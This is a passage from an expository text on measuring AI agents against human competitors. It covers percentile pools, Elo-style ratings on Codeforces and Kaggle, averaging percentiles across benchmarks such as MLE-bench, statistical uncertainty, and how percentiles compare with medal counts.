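One remedy is to remove casual entrants before calculating the percentile. The rule for removing them should depend on something other than their scores, such as how long they took part or whether they had entered contests before. Martínez's pool of first-time takers meets this condition, because first-time status is known before the exam. His pool of people who passed does not, because membership depends on the score. A system that misses the pass mark by one point gets a percentile of 0 in that pool, the same as one that answers nothing.

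Filtering by effort can still remove the wrong people. A skilled competitor may submit once, get a good score and leave, while a beginner may submit every day for a month. Filtering also lets the evaluator influence the result. In the example with 40 casual teams, an evaluator can report 76 or 60, depending on whether they want a high or low number. Evaluators should therefore fix the rule before they know the agent's score, and publish the number of teams it removed. Tan and colleagues advise particular caution when comparing papers that filter their pools differently.

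Naming the pool is easy and prevents the worst misunderstandings. OpenAI's claim would have been less impressive if it had placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of February test takers, most of whom had failed before. Similarly, "worse than all ten of the best human entries" is clearer than "0th percentile". But the name helps only readers who know something about the people in the pool. Lawyers know who takes the bar exam in February, but few people know who entered a particular Kaggle contest in 2021.

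Reporting the result against several pools is better because it shows how much the score depends on the pool. Martínez's four rows show that GPT-4 did much better than the typical February taker and about as well as the typical person who passed. For a Kaggle contest, an evaluator could give the agent's percentile among all teams, among teams that beat a standard program such as AutoGluon, and among medal winners. Ratings go further by estimating each opponent's strength, but they need results from many contests.

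If there is room for only one pool, it should usually be the full one, with the agent's place and the number of teams. If readers know that five of 200 teams beat an agent, they can work out that its percentile among the top ten is 50. The reverse calculation doesn't work, because an agent at the 0th percentile among the top ten could be anywhere from the 0th to the 95th percentile of the whole field.

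Even in a well-chosen pool, people's scores may not reflect their full ability. Martínez points out that people taking the bar exam have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, since a higher score brings them almost no professional benefit. Some of the lawyers GPT-4 outscored might have done better if they had needed to. Kaggle entrants do have a reason to keep improving their scores, at least near the top of the leaderboard, where a few places can decide who wins a medal or a prize.

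## Ratings that allow for the strength of the field

Tenth place among 100 strong programmers is a better result than tenth place among 100 beginners, but both have the same percentile rank. Ratings distinguish the two results. A rating is estimated from results in many contests, and it rises more after a win over a strong opponent than after a win over a weak one.

### The Elo formula

Most contest ratings descend from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. If two players have ratings A and B, the expected chance that the first beats the second is

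1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance, while a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated player a 64% chance, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K is a fixed number such as 32. When a player rated 1,600 meets one rated 1,500, the higher-rated player's expected result is 0.64. If that player wins, their rating rises by 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points. If they lose, it falls by 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, because a loss was less likely. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

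### From two players to thousands

Codeforces is a website that hosts live programming contests, often with thousands of entrants. In *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015), its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, explains how the site extends Elo's formula to a whole field. For each entrant, Codeforces adds up the chances that each of the others will finish ahead. That sum plus 1 is the entrant's expected place.

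Suppose someone rated 1,500 comes tenth against 100 opponents also rated 1,500. Their expected place was 51. Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, √(51 × 10) = 22.6, and finds the rating that would have made 22.6 the expected place, which is 1,724. It then moves the person's rating halfway there, to 1,612. If the opponents had been rated 2,000, the expected place would have been 95.7, and coming tenth would have raised the person's rating to 1,824. (Codeforces also makes a small correction to stop ratings from rising over time.) According to *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System* (rng_58, 2017), roughly a quarter of a new rating comes from the latest contest and the rest from earlier ones.

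Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, describe an alternative, Elo-MMR. For each contest, it finds the performance level at which an entrant would be expected to finish in the place they did. It combines this with the previous estimate of the entrant's skill, allowing for possible changes in skill since then. It also limits how much one unusual result can change a rating. On Codeforces data, Elo-MMR predicted results more accurately than the site's own system.

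### Estimating an AI's rating on Codeforces

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem and submitted no more than ten, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its simulated places in past Codeforces contests put it ahead of about 46% of entrants. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its rating as about 1,300.

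*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard method for turning solved problems into a rating and a percentile. The researchers used 54 Codeforces contests from May to November 2024. A bot submitted each AI's programs to Codeforces, which judged them with its hidden tests. The researchers calculated the AI's score in each contest from the problems it solved and its failed attempts, and found the place that score would have earned. They then found the rating that matched that place, averaged these ratings over all the contests, and looked up the average in a table of Codeforces users' ratings. OpenAI's o1-mini had a rating of 1,578, at the 89th percentile.

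For most models, the ratings from single contests had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, because solving one more problem could change a model's place a lot. Averaging over 54 contests cut the error to about 50 points. An error of that size would move o1-mini down to about the 87th percentile or up to about the 91st.

In the same table, AlphaCode's rating of 1,300 is at about the 67th percentile, although it beat 46% of entrants. This is probably because regular competitors fill most of the places in any contest, while each user appears only once in a list of users, however often they compete.

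### Which users count

OpenAI compares its models with "active" Codeforces users, while Quan and colleagues used public ratings collected in November 2024. The table shows where OpenAI's estimated ratings fall in each pool.

| Model | Estimated rating | Percentile given by OpenAI | Percentile in CodeElo's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 | 31 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 | 63 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 | 92 |
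| o1-ioi | 2,214 | 98 | Above 99 |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8 | Above 99 |

The two pools disagree most about GPT-4o. About 14% of the users in CodeElo's table had ratings below 440, and many were probably newcomers. Removing everyone below 440 would lower GPT-4o's percentile from 31 to about 20, so newcomers alone do not explain the gap. The pools also differ near the top. The top 1% starts at 2,157 in CodeElo's table, but *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) puts a rating of 2,400 in the top 1% of active users.

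A more selective pool can change the percentile far more. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best school-age programmers. The model had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants and placed at the 49th percentile. The problems and rules differ from those on Codeforces, so the pool may not account for the whole drop from the 98th percentile.

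### Attempts, time and penalties

Quan and colleagues allowed eight attempts at each problem, and OpenAI allowed ten. But o3 generated 1,162 programs for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose which to submit, so the number of attempts understates how much it could try. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but o3's first submission was correct.

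People earn fewer points the longer they take. Quan and colleagues assumed that an AI would submit within the first minute, so it lost no points for time. OpenAI considered that too generous, since a model can work on every problem at once. It instead gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI notes that using o3's real speed on a very large computer cluster would have given it a higher rating.

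Failed attempts lose points only if a correct one follows, so the order of submission matters. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scored five models on eight contests twice, once with the correct program submitted first and once with all the failures first. The largest difference was 394 points, for one model in one contest, but the average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average was 17 points when the model wrote three programs for each problem and 70 when it wrote nine. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the expected penalty instead, which avoids choosing a favourable or unfavourable order.

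Chance and the choice of contests had larger effects. When Zheng and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2 three times on the same eight contests, its average rating was 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third. In CodeElo's table, those ratings are at about the 96th and 85th percentiles. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, which is for weaker entrants, but each rating comes from only two contests.

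Quan and colleagues found a similar problem using many more contests. Their rating for o1-mini was 1,197 in contests that combined Divisions 1 and 2, but 1,906 in the easier Division 3. If the rating had fully allowed for the strength of the field, the two numbers would have been about equal. One possible reason is that Elo's formula describes ability with a single number, while AI models have uneven abilities. Codeforces rates problems so that a person has a 50% chance of solving one that matches their own rating. o3, with an estimated rating of 2,724, solved a problem rated 3,400 but failed one rated 2,000, which a person with o3's rating would almost always solve.

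### Simulated and live results in 2026

Codeforces bars entrants, even unofficial ones, from using AI to solve problems in its rated rounds, under a rule Mirzayanov announced in 2024. Most AI ratings are therefore estimates from past contests. *Solvita* (2026), for example, describes its figures as estimates comparable with human ratings, not official account ratings.

Despite the rule, Li and colleagues entered GrandCode, a system of cooperating AI models, in three live rounds in March 2026, each time under a different username. It came first in all three. Two were in Division 2, which is mainly for lower-rated people. The third combined Divisions 1 and 2, so it is the best evidence that GrandCode can beat the strongest competitors. Each win gives a percentile of 100, but the win in the combined round would count for more in a rating.

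Ratings can also separate models that are too close to the top for percentiles to distinguish. In February 2026 Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement gave the model a Codeforces rating of 3,455. OpenAI had already placed o3 at the 99.8th percentile, so no later model could gain more than 0.2 points on that scale. If both ratings are taken at face value, Deep Think's lead of 731 rating points means that it would finish ahead of o3 in about 98.5% of contests. The true figure could be quite different, because the two companies estimated the ratings separately. A model's rating may also be missing for reasons unrelated to its ability. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) omits a Codeforces result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because of repeated connection timeouts.

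### Agent K among Kaggle users

Grosnit and colleagues used Elo-MMR to compare Agent K with the 7,311 Kaggle users who had entered at least three of the same competitions. Agent K had made late entries to these old competitions. Its rating was 1,694, higher than about 82% of the users' ratings, the most common of which were between 1,400 and 1,500. The rating allows for the strength of Agent K's opponents, but not for its use of tools newer than theirs.

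Agent K's rating was also slightly above the median for the Kaggle Masters in the pool, but it was higher than only 82% of the pool as a whole. The ratings therefore do not show that Agent K is better than about 99% of people on Kaggle, even though Grosnit and colleagues describe Masters as the top 2% of more than 200,000 users. The Masters' ratings may be this low partly because the researchers used people's titles at the time of writing, and some Masters probably entered the older competitions before they were that good.

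Ratings can also help readers interpret a result from a single contest. For each competition that awarded medals, Grosnit and colleagues calculated the average rating of the medal winners. Reporting this average beside a percentile would show whether the people near the top of the leaderboard had done well in other contests.

### Ratings among agents only

Some Elo ratings involve no people. Audran-Reiss and colleagues treated every pair of agents that had attempted the same MLE-bench task as opponents, and the agent with the better score won. A 100-point lead in these ratings means the usual expected win rate of about 64%, but only against another agent.

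Such ratings don't measure how agents compare with people. Adding 1,000 points to every agent's rating would leave the differences between ratings, and so the predictions, unchanged. An agent rated 1,600 on this scale could be better or worse than every person on Kaggle. To connect the scale to people, researchers would have to include human results in the same comparisons.

Ratings among agents still help decide which agent is better. *SWE-Duel* (2026) rates 11 coding agents by having them set programming tasks for one another. After ten of the agents had all played each other, it could place the eleventh, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five matches instead of ten. This method needs no human leaderboard, so it also works for tasks that people have never attempted in a contest.

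### What a rating needs

Ebtekar and Liu's method assumes many entrants in each contest, because a place in a small field gives only a rough idea of how well an entrant performed. Accurate ratings also require entrants to meet in many contests. Three shared competitions, the minimum in Agent K's pool, may not be enough to rate one person precisely, although errors for individuals matter less when the pool has thousands of people.

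The meaning of a rating also changes over time. Mirzayanov says the highest ratings on Codeforces tend to keep rising, which the site tries to correct after each round. People's skills change as well. The top-rated competitor in one 2015 round was rated 3,503, but that does not show that this person was better than Deep Think, rated 3,455 in 2026.

Converting a rating to a percentile requires a list of people to compare it with, and the choice of list can matter as much as it did for GPT-4o. An evaluator who reports the percentile should also give the rating, the number of contests behind it, the date of the list and the rule for who counts as active. Readers could then look up the same rating in another list.

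## Averaging percentiles over many competitions

A mean percentile on a benchmark combines many attempts. The 81.5 that Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported for their agent comes from 90 runs, three on each of 30 contests. Researchers usually average an agent's percentiles within each contest and then average across contests, weighting each equally. If someone picks a contest at random and then picks one of its human entrants at random, the mean percentile is the chance that the agent beats that person.

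Some groups keep an agent's best run in a contest instead of averaging its runs. Qiang and colleagues, for example, keep the better of two. If the agent's percentile varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, this raises its expected percentile by about 5.6 points.

### Valid submissions and their quality

When failed runs count as zero, the mean percentile equals the share of runs that produce a valid submission multiplied by the mean percentile of those submissions. Two agents can therefore have similar means even if one fails more often but ranks higher when its submissions are valid.

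Ko and colleagues published both parts for several search policies, which are rules for choosing the program an agent runs next. Base AIDE runs every program it writes. The other two policies in the table draft four programs at each step and use a second AI model's predictions of what each would print. Fusion combines the four into a new program. UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the one with the best predicted score, after adding a bonus for uncertain predictions. Each policy ran 51 times for eight hours, three times on each of 17 contests.

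| Policy | Valid submissions | Mean percentile if valid | Mean with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base AIDE | 78.4% | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Fusion | 96.1% | 49.1 | 47.2 |
| UCB | 88.2% | 51.1 | 45.1 |

Fusion leads AIDE by about ten points mostly because it fails less often. If AIDE had submitted as reliably as Fusion, with no improvement in quality, its mean would have been 45.2.

UCB appears to do better than Fusion when it submits, but the two averages cover different runs. UCB's six failures were all in contests where every policy ranked low, such as cleaning up scanned documents and identifying birds from recordings. Fusion produced valid submissions in five of the six matching runs, but they averaged only about the 22nd percentile, which lowered its overall average. A fair comparison of quality uses only the runs where both policies submitted. In those 44 runs, UCB averaged 52.1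 and Fusion 52.2.

In a separate set of 12-hour runs, UCB averaged 52.1, Fusion 47.5 and AIDE 45.4. 84.3% of AIDE's submissions were valid, so its valid submissions averaged about 53.9, slightly above UCB's 53.2. UCB's whole lead over AIDE in these runs came from making invalid submissions less often.

### Equal steps in percentile, unequal steps in skill

A rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile in one contest adds as much to the mean as a rise from the 89th to the 99th. But if the entrants' skill follows a normal curve, the first rise requires a skill gain of 0.25 standard deviations and the second requires 1.10. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that gains become harder at higher percentiles because the people still ahead are more skilled.

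One remedy is to convert each percentile to its normal quantile (its position on the normal curve), average the quantiles, and convert the result back to a percentile. This can reverse the order in which two agents rank when their percentiles are averaged directly.

| | First contest | Second contest | Mean percentile | Mean by normal quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 99 | 74.5 | 87.8 |
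| Agent B | 62 | 89 | 75.5 | 77.8 |

The conversion fails at the ends of the scale, because percentiles of 0 and 100 become minus and plus infinity. A common fix adds one imaginary entrant and credits the agent with half a win against that entrant. An agent that beats all 50 people then gets a position of 2.33, and one that beats all 1,000 gets 3.29. An agent that crashes in the larger contest gets −3.29. If it reaches the 90th percentile in another contest, it ends up at about the 16th percentile overall, whereas the ordinary mean of its percentiles would be 45. The conversion also depends on the assumption that skill follows a normal curve, which nobody can confirm from a leaderboard.

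The ordinary mean is probably the better headline figure, since it is the probability of beating a randomly chosen competitor in a randomly chosen competition. But it counts a five-point gap near the top the same as one in the middle, although the gap near the top usually represents a larger difference in skill.

### Which contests go into the average

The choice of contests can change the mean much more than the choice of scale. Qiang and colleagues published the average HumanRank of their eight models in each of 50 contests. These averages range from 0 to 100, with a mean of 35.4. The mean is 75.7 for the ten contests where the models did best and 4.8 for the ten where they did worst.

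The choice can also change which model leads. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 37.5 on the language contests, compared with 28.5 for DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 led by 38.1 to 32.7 on the tabular contests. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that an average with equal weights can hide such strengths and weaknesses.

Researchers sometimes leave contests out for practical reasons. Ko and colleagues used 17 of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite, excluding five on which their agents rarely made progress. If Fusion had scored zero on those five, its eight-hour mean would have been 36.5 instead of 47.2. The excluded contests are not hard for every agent. The models in MLE-Dojo averaged 63.5, 47.4, 42.3 and 3.6 on four of them. A mean over the other 17 is a fair way to compare search policies, but it is not a score on MLE-bench Lite.

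Changing the weights has a similar effect. SWE-bench Verified scores agents by the share of its 500 software-repair tasks they solve, drawn from 12 code projects. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) gave each project equal weight instead of each task, which moved agents' scores by up to 12 points. One agent led another 79.2% to 78.8% with the original weights but trailed it 76.8% to 78.0% with the new ones.

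### Medians and performance profiles

The median is the middle value when the percentiles are in order. For the 50 averages in MLE-Dojo, it is 31.4, four points below the mean, because a few contests have very high values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training AI systems through rewards, notes that outliers can dominate a mean, while a median ignores how far the other values are from the middle. It recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. For MLE-Dojo, the interquartile mean is about 32.

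These alternatives are less useful for percentiles than for raw scores. A percentile cannot go below 0 or above 100, so one contest among 17 can move the mean by at most 5.9 points. The alternatives can also hide failures. AIDE failed in 21.6% of its eight-hour runs, and an interquartile mean over those runs would leave out all of those failures.

A performance profile keeps more of the information by giving the share of contests in which the percentile exceeds each possible threshold. Four points are enough to show the shape of the profile for MLE-Dojo's 50 averages.

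| Average HumanRank above | Contests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| 25 | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| 50 | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| 75 | 4 of 50 | 8% |

Both simpler summaries can be read from the full curve. As *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, the mean is the area under the curve, and the median is the point where it crosses 50%.

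Profiles also help with the problem of unequal steps. If one agent's curve is above another's at every threshold, that agent has the higher average on any scale that preserves the order of the percentiles, including normal quantiles. If the curves cross, as they do for agents A and B above, which agent has the higher average can depend on the scale.

### How uncertain the mean is

A mean percentile could change if the researchers reran the agent, chose other contests, or compared it with other people. Published standard errors rarely account for all three sources of variation.

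Ko and colleagues calculated their standard errors from the averages of three passes through the 17 contests. These errors cover only variation between runs. For the 12-hour runs, the results are 45.4 ± 4.8 for AIDE and 52.1 ± 0.8 for UCB. With only three averages, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96, so AIDE's interval is about 25 to 66. UCB's small standard error may be partly luck.

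The bootstrap also estimates uncertainty, by repeatedly drawing at random from the existing results, with replacement, and measuring how much the mean varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that drawing from three runs per task gives confidence intervals that are too narrow, while drawing from ten gives good ones.

More runs cannot remove the uncertainty from the choice of contests. Suppose that researchers draw K contests at random from a large collection and run the agent R times on each. If the agent's long-run average varies between contests with a standard deviation of C, and its results within a contest vary with a standard deviation of S, the standard error of the mean is

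√(C²/K + S²/(KR))

Across MLE-Dojo's 50 contests, the standard deviation of the averages is about 26 points. If the standard deviation is 26 points between contests (C) and 20 points between runs on the same contest (S), then 17 contests with three runs each give a standard error of 6.9 points. Ten times as many runs per contest would lower it only to 6.4, while twice as many contests would lower it to 4.9.

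The human pool matters less in an average over many contests. If the entrants in Ko and colleagues' 17 contests were independent random draws, sampling error in the pools would add at most about 0.7 points. But averaging does not remove bias in who enters.

### Why close ranks are often undecided

When two agents attempt the same contests, much of the luck in which contests the researchers chose affects both agents alike. The best way to compare them is therefore to calculate the difference between their percentiles in each contest and put an interval on the average difference. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends this and warns that two agents can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap.

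Ko and colleagues calculated standard errors for such differences by resampling contests. In the 12-hour runs, UCB led AIDE by 6.7 ± 2.5 points, which is good evidence of an improvement on contests of this kind. Fusion led by 2.1 ± 3.1, which could easily be due to chance. Of the five policies they tested against AIDE, only UCB led by more than two standard errors, and the largest of five measured leads tends to be an overestimate.

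*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents tune the settings of machine-learning models, also reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It resamples the tasks 20,000 times, using the same selection for every method, and measures variation between repeated runs on its own. Some agents ran only once, and the paper cautions that their intervals do not cover variation between runs.

A few runs per contest can't resolve small gaps between agents' average percentiles, even if the contests are perfectly chosen. Suppose an agent's percentile varies between runs of the same contest with a standard deviation of 20 points. If two agents each complete three runs on each of 17 contests, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 4.0 points from run variation alone. Reducing that to one point would take about 47 runs per contest. A single crash in a run that would otherwise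 have reached the 90th percentile lowers an agent's average by 1.8 points, which is enough to reverse many published rankings.

Huang found the same problem among the ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. For 39 of the 45 possible pairs, the difference was either statistically uncertain or smaller than two percentage points. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no difference was clearly above zero.

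### Averages from different papers

Standard errors from different papers may not measure the same thing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report 81.5 ± 3.2 for their agent and 72.7 ± 0.7 for the strongest rival, CobraAgent. The larger error is probably based on all 90 runs, so it includes differences between contests. The smaller one looks like the variation between three overall averages. The medal rates in the same table support this reading, because their agent's error there matches what 90 independent runs would give, while CobraAgent's is far too small. The smaller error is therefore not evidence that CobraAgent is more consistent.

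An agent's mean percentile also depends on its computing budget. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent ran on eight GPUs for 24 hours, while CobraAgent ran on one GPU for 24 hours. After three hours, their agent had used 24 GPU-hours, the same as CobraAgent's full run, and its mean was 71.7, slightly below CobraAgent's 72.7. With an older language model, their agent averaged 56.8 after 24 hours on one GPU and 71.8 after 24 hours on eight.

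Even contests with the same name may not be equivalent. In a tabular contest from December 2021, the eight models in MLE-Dojo averaged a HumanRank of 100, while the six policies in Ko and colleagues' eight-hour runs averaged between 46 and 73. The models differed, but the test data may have differed too. Qiang and colleagues caution that their data splits may have made some contests look easier or harder.

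Averaging such results together, or ranking agents by their mean percentiles in separate papers, mixes differences in ability with differences in contests, human pools and time limits. A fair comparison uses only the contests that both agents attempted, with the same test data, leaderboard, formula, computing budget and rule for failures. Readers can make this comparison only if researchers publish each run's percentile in every contest as well as the mean.

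## Percentiles compared with medal counts

An agent's mean percentile rises with every team it beats, while the medal rate, MLE-bench's headline measure, counts only finishes near the top. Coming last and just missing a bronze both add nothing to the medal rate, so the two measures can rank the same agents in different orders.

### Kaggle's medal rules

The place an entrant needs for a medal depends on how many teams entered. Chan and colleagues apply Kaggle's medal rules to every contest in MLE-bench, including those where Kaggle gave no medals.

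| Teams | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

Gold goes to the top 5 of 50 teams (10%), the top 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) and the top 19 of 4,539 (0.4%). As the field grows from 249 to 1,000 teams, the number of medal places stays at about 100, so the bronze cut-off moves from the top 40% to the top 10%. An agent at the 80th percentile wins a bronze among 400 teams but no medal among 1,000.

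### Whether a medal means the same in every contest

Chan and colleagues write that the cut-offs vary so that a medal "should always reflect a similar level of achievement". But Audran-Reiss and colleagues argue from the same table that a medal does not represent the same performance in different contests, because the cut-offs change with the number of entrants.

Whether Audran-Reiss and colleagues are right depends on who enters the large contests. Their argument clearly holds if entrants to large and small contests are equally skilled. In that case, an agent better than 75% of entrants would win at least a bronze in about 99% of contests with 50 teams, but in almost none with 1,000.

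Large contests may attract more casual entrants, though. Suppose a small contest has only serious teams, while a contest with 1,000 teams has 250 serious ones and 750 casual ones who finish below them. The bronze cutoff of 100th place in the large contest then takes in the top 40% of serious teams, the same as in the small contest. The silver cutoff of 50th place also matches, at 20%. But the 12 gold places go to only 4.8% of the serious teams, compared with 10% in a contest of 50. So Kaggle's bronze and silver could mean roughly the same thing in small and large contests, but only if about three-quarters of a large field is casual. Gold would still be harder to win in a large contest.

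Leaderboards do not show how many entrants were casual, but the results of Ko and colleagues give a hint. In the eight-hour runs, the six versions of their agent made 306 attempts at 17 contests. They won medals in 47 of 126 attempts (37%) at the seven contests with fewer than 1,000 teams, and in 20 of 180 (11%) at the ten larger ones. The larger contests may also have been harder, so field size may not explain the whole gap, but some of the medals clearly depended on it. In a contest about requests for free pizza, which had 462 teams, an agent needed only about the 78th percentile for a bronze, and 14 of 18 attempts won a medal. The same percentile would not have won a medal in any of the ten larger contests.

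### Golds and percentiles in the same experiment

Ko and colleagues used these 306 attempts to explain why they prefer percentiles. The attempts won 31 golds, 17 of them from 18 attempts at the insults contest, where fifth place among 50 teams was enough for gold. Because nearly every attempt there won gold, that contest raised every version's gold rate but showed almost nothing about which version was better. Twelve of the 17 contests produced no gold, and nine produced no medals.

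The six versions differ in how they choose the next program to run. Besides base AIDE, Fusion and UCB, three others also rely on predicted output. Pairwise has a language model compare four drafts two at a time, Sequential revises a draft three times, and Best-of-N picks the draft with the best predicted score.

| Version | Golds | Medals of any kind | Invalid submissions | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
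| Pairwise | 8 | 14 | 4 | 42.8 |
| Base AIDE | 6 | 11 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Sequential | 6 | 11 | 5 | 41.1 |
| UCB | 5 | 11 | 6 | 45.1 |
| Fusion | 3 | 11 | 2 | 47.2 |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 9 | 6 | 39.5 |

Base AIDE won gold twice as often as Fusion (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%), but its mean percentile was about ten points lower. Fusion did better in the attempts that won no gold, with 46 valid submissions at an average percentile of 45.8. Base AIDE had 34 at an average of about 38, and its 11 invalid submissions counted as zero.

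This reversal is weaker evidence against medals than it looks. The two versions differed by three golds in 51 attempts each, which could easily be luck, and they won the same number of medals overall. The ties are stronger evidence, because the medal rate could not separate four versions that each won 11 medals but had mean percentiles ranging from 36.9 to 47.2.

Part of that range in percentiles reflects reliability, since failed attempts lower the mean. In a contest on identifying birds from recordings, the six versions' average percentiles ranged from 0 to 36.6, and three versions never produced a valid submission. The medal rate did not show this difference because no attempt won a medal.

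### CobraAgent and AIRA2

Much stronger agents show a larger reversal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their agent, AIRA2, with other groups' agents on 30 MLE-bench contests. The table gives some of the results after 24 hours.

| Agent | Mean percentile | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | 81.5 | 72.2% | 65.6% | 41.1% |
| CobraAgent | 72.7 | 78.9% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
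| FM-Agent 2.0 | 69.6 | 61.1% | 57.8% | 36.7% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 57.6 | 52.2% | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| PiEvolve | 54.1 | 54.4% | 50.0% | 27.8% |

CobraAgent won a medal more often than AIRA2, but had a lower mean percentile and far fewer golds. The two measures can rank agents differently because medal counts depend on how often an agent reaches the medal cutoff, while mean percentile depends on how many competitors it beats on average. For example, if two agents enter the same two contests with 1,000 teams each, one might reach the 92nd percentile in both, which gives it two bronzes and a mean of 92. The other might reach 99.5 in one contest and 88 in the other, which gives it one gold and a mean of 93.75.

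AIRA2's results resemble those of the agent with one gold. AIRA2 averaged 97.0 in 23 of the 30 contests and 30.7 in the other seven. Only 6.7% of its runs won bronze, because runs that won a medal usually won silver or gold. CobraAgent won bronze in 25.6% of its runs.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give percentiles for individual contests only for their own agent, but CobraAgent's totals imply that some of its medals came from contests with fewer than 1,000 teams. If every contest had at least 1,000 teams, its bronzes would be worth at least 90 points each, its silvers 95 and its golds almost 99. Its medals alone would then give it a mean of about 74, which is higher than its actual mean of 72.7. In a large contest, the percentiles that earned medals in the smaller ones would have earned a lower medal or none. AIRA2 entered the same contests, so it had the same easier cut-offs available.

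The evidence for CobraAgent's lead in medals is also weak. If each agent had 90 independent runs, that 6.7-point lead is about one standard error, while AIRA2's lead in golds is nearly four standard errors. These results don't show that AIRA2 is the better design, since it had far more computing power.

A higher gold rate does not guarantee a higher percentile either. PiEvolve won three times as many golds as ML-Master 2.0, and slightly more medals overall, but its mean percentile was 3.5 points lower. It must have ranked lower in the contests where it won no medal.

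### Whether medals are noisier

Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer the percentile partly because a small change in score near a medal cut-off can decide whether an agent wins a medal. They add that an agent could climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task without changing its medal rate.

Their experiments compared several versions of AIRA2. This offers a way to test the claim about noise, because a better measure should show the differences between versions more clearly. The table shows the improvement from each of the four changes that made the most difference, divided by its standard error. All versions attempted the same contests, so the true ratios are probably higher, but the columns can still be roughly compared.

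| Change to the agent | Mean percentile | Bronze or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer language model | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Eight GPUs instead of one | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Scoring on fixed data that the agent cannot see | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Building on earlier solutions | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The percentile shows two of the changes more clearly than the medal rate does, and the other two about as clearly. The gold rate shows the change least clearly in every row. So the objection about noise applies strongly to golds but only moderately to medals in general.

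Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured how varied an agent's first ideas for a contest were, using about 11,000 runs, and found that agents with more varied ideas did better. The correlation was stronger with percentiles than with medal rates. This could be because percentiles are less noisy, or because variety also affects attempts too weak to win medals. In a follow-up experiment, agents told to propose similar ideas produced valid submissions in 90 to 92% of runs, compared with 98% for the others. Some of those extra failures would have lowered the average percentile without changing the medal rate.

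### What medals do better

A person needs five golds to become a Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank, so Kaggle users know roughly how much work a gold takes. This can also lead them to overrate an AI's golds. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1-preview model, running in AIDE, averaged seven golds across the 75 contests. Their caveats include the different test data and the agent's newer tools.

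Winning a medal is also harder than finishing above the median. In the same experiment, o1-preview finished above the human median in 29.4% of attempts and won a medal in 16.9%. Casual entrants can make the median easy to beat, so the medal rate is better evidence that an agent can compete with serious entrants.

Where the cut-off is a fixed place, weak entrants do not make a medal easier to win. Suppose an agent comes 150th of 500 teams, and then 400 beginners join and all finish below it. Its percentile rises from 70 to 83, but it still has no medal, because bronze requires 100th place or better. In contests with 1,000 or more teams, weak entrants do make bronze and silver easier to win, because their cut-offs rise with the number of teams. If 1,000 beginners join a contest of 1,000 teams, the number of medal places doubles to 200, and the agent in 150th place gets a bronze. Gold is less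 affected, since its cut-off moves only from 12th place to 14th.

Medals also give more credit than percentiles do for the last improvements to a good solution. Climbing from 60th to 12th place among 1,000 teams adds only 4.8 points to a percentile but turns a bronze into a gold. Audran-Reiss and colleagues note that in some contests the difficulty lies in these last improvements. An evaluator has to report golds and silvers separately to show such gains, because the overall medal rate counts a bronze and a gold the same.

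A medal rate needs no special rule for failed runs. Neither a crashed run nor a mediocre submission earns a medal, so two research groups that count every attempt cannot get different medal rates by treating crashes differently.

### Medals and percentiles as training rewards

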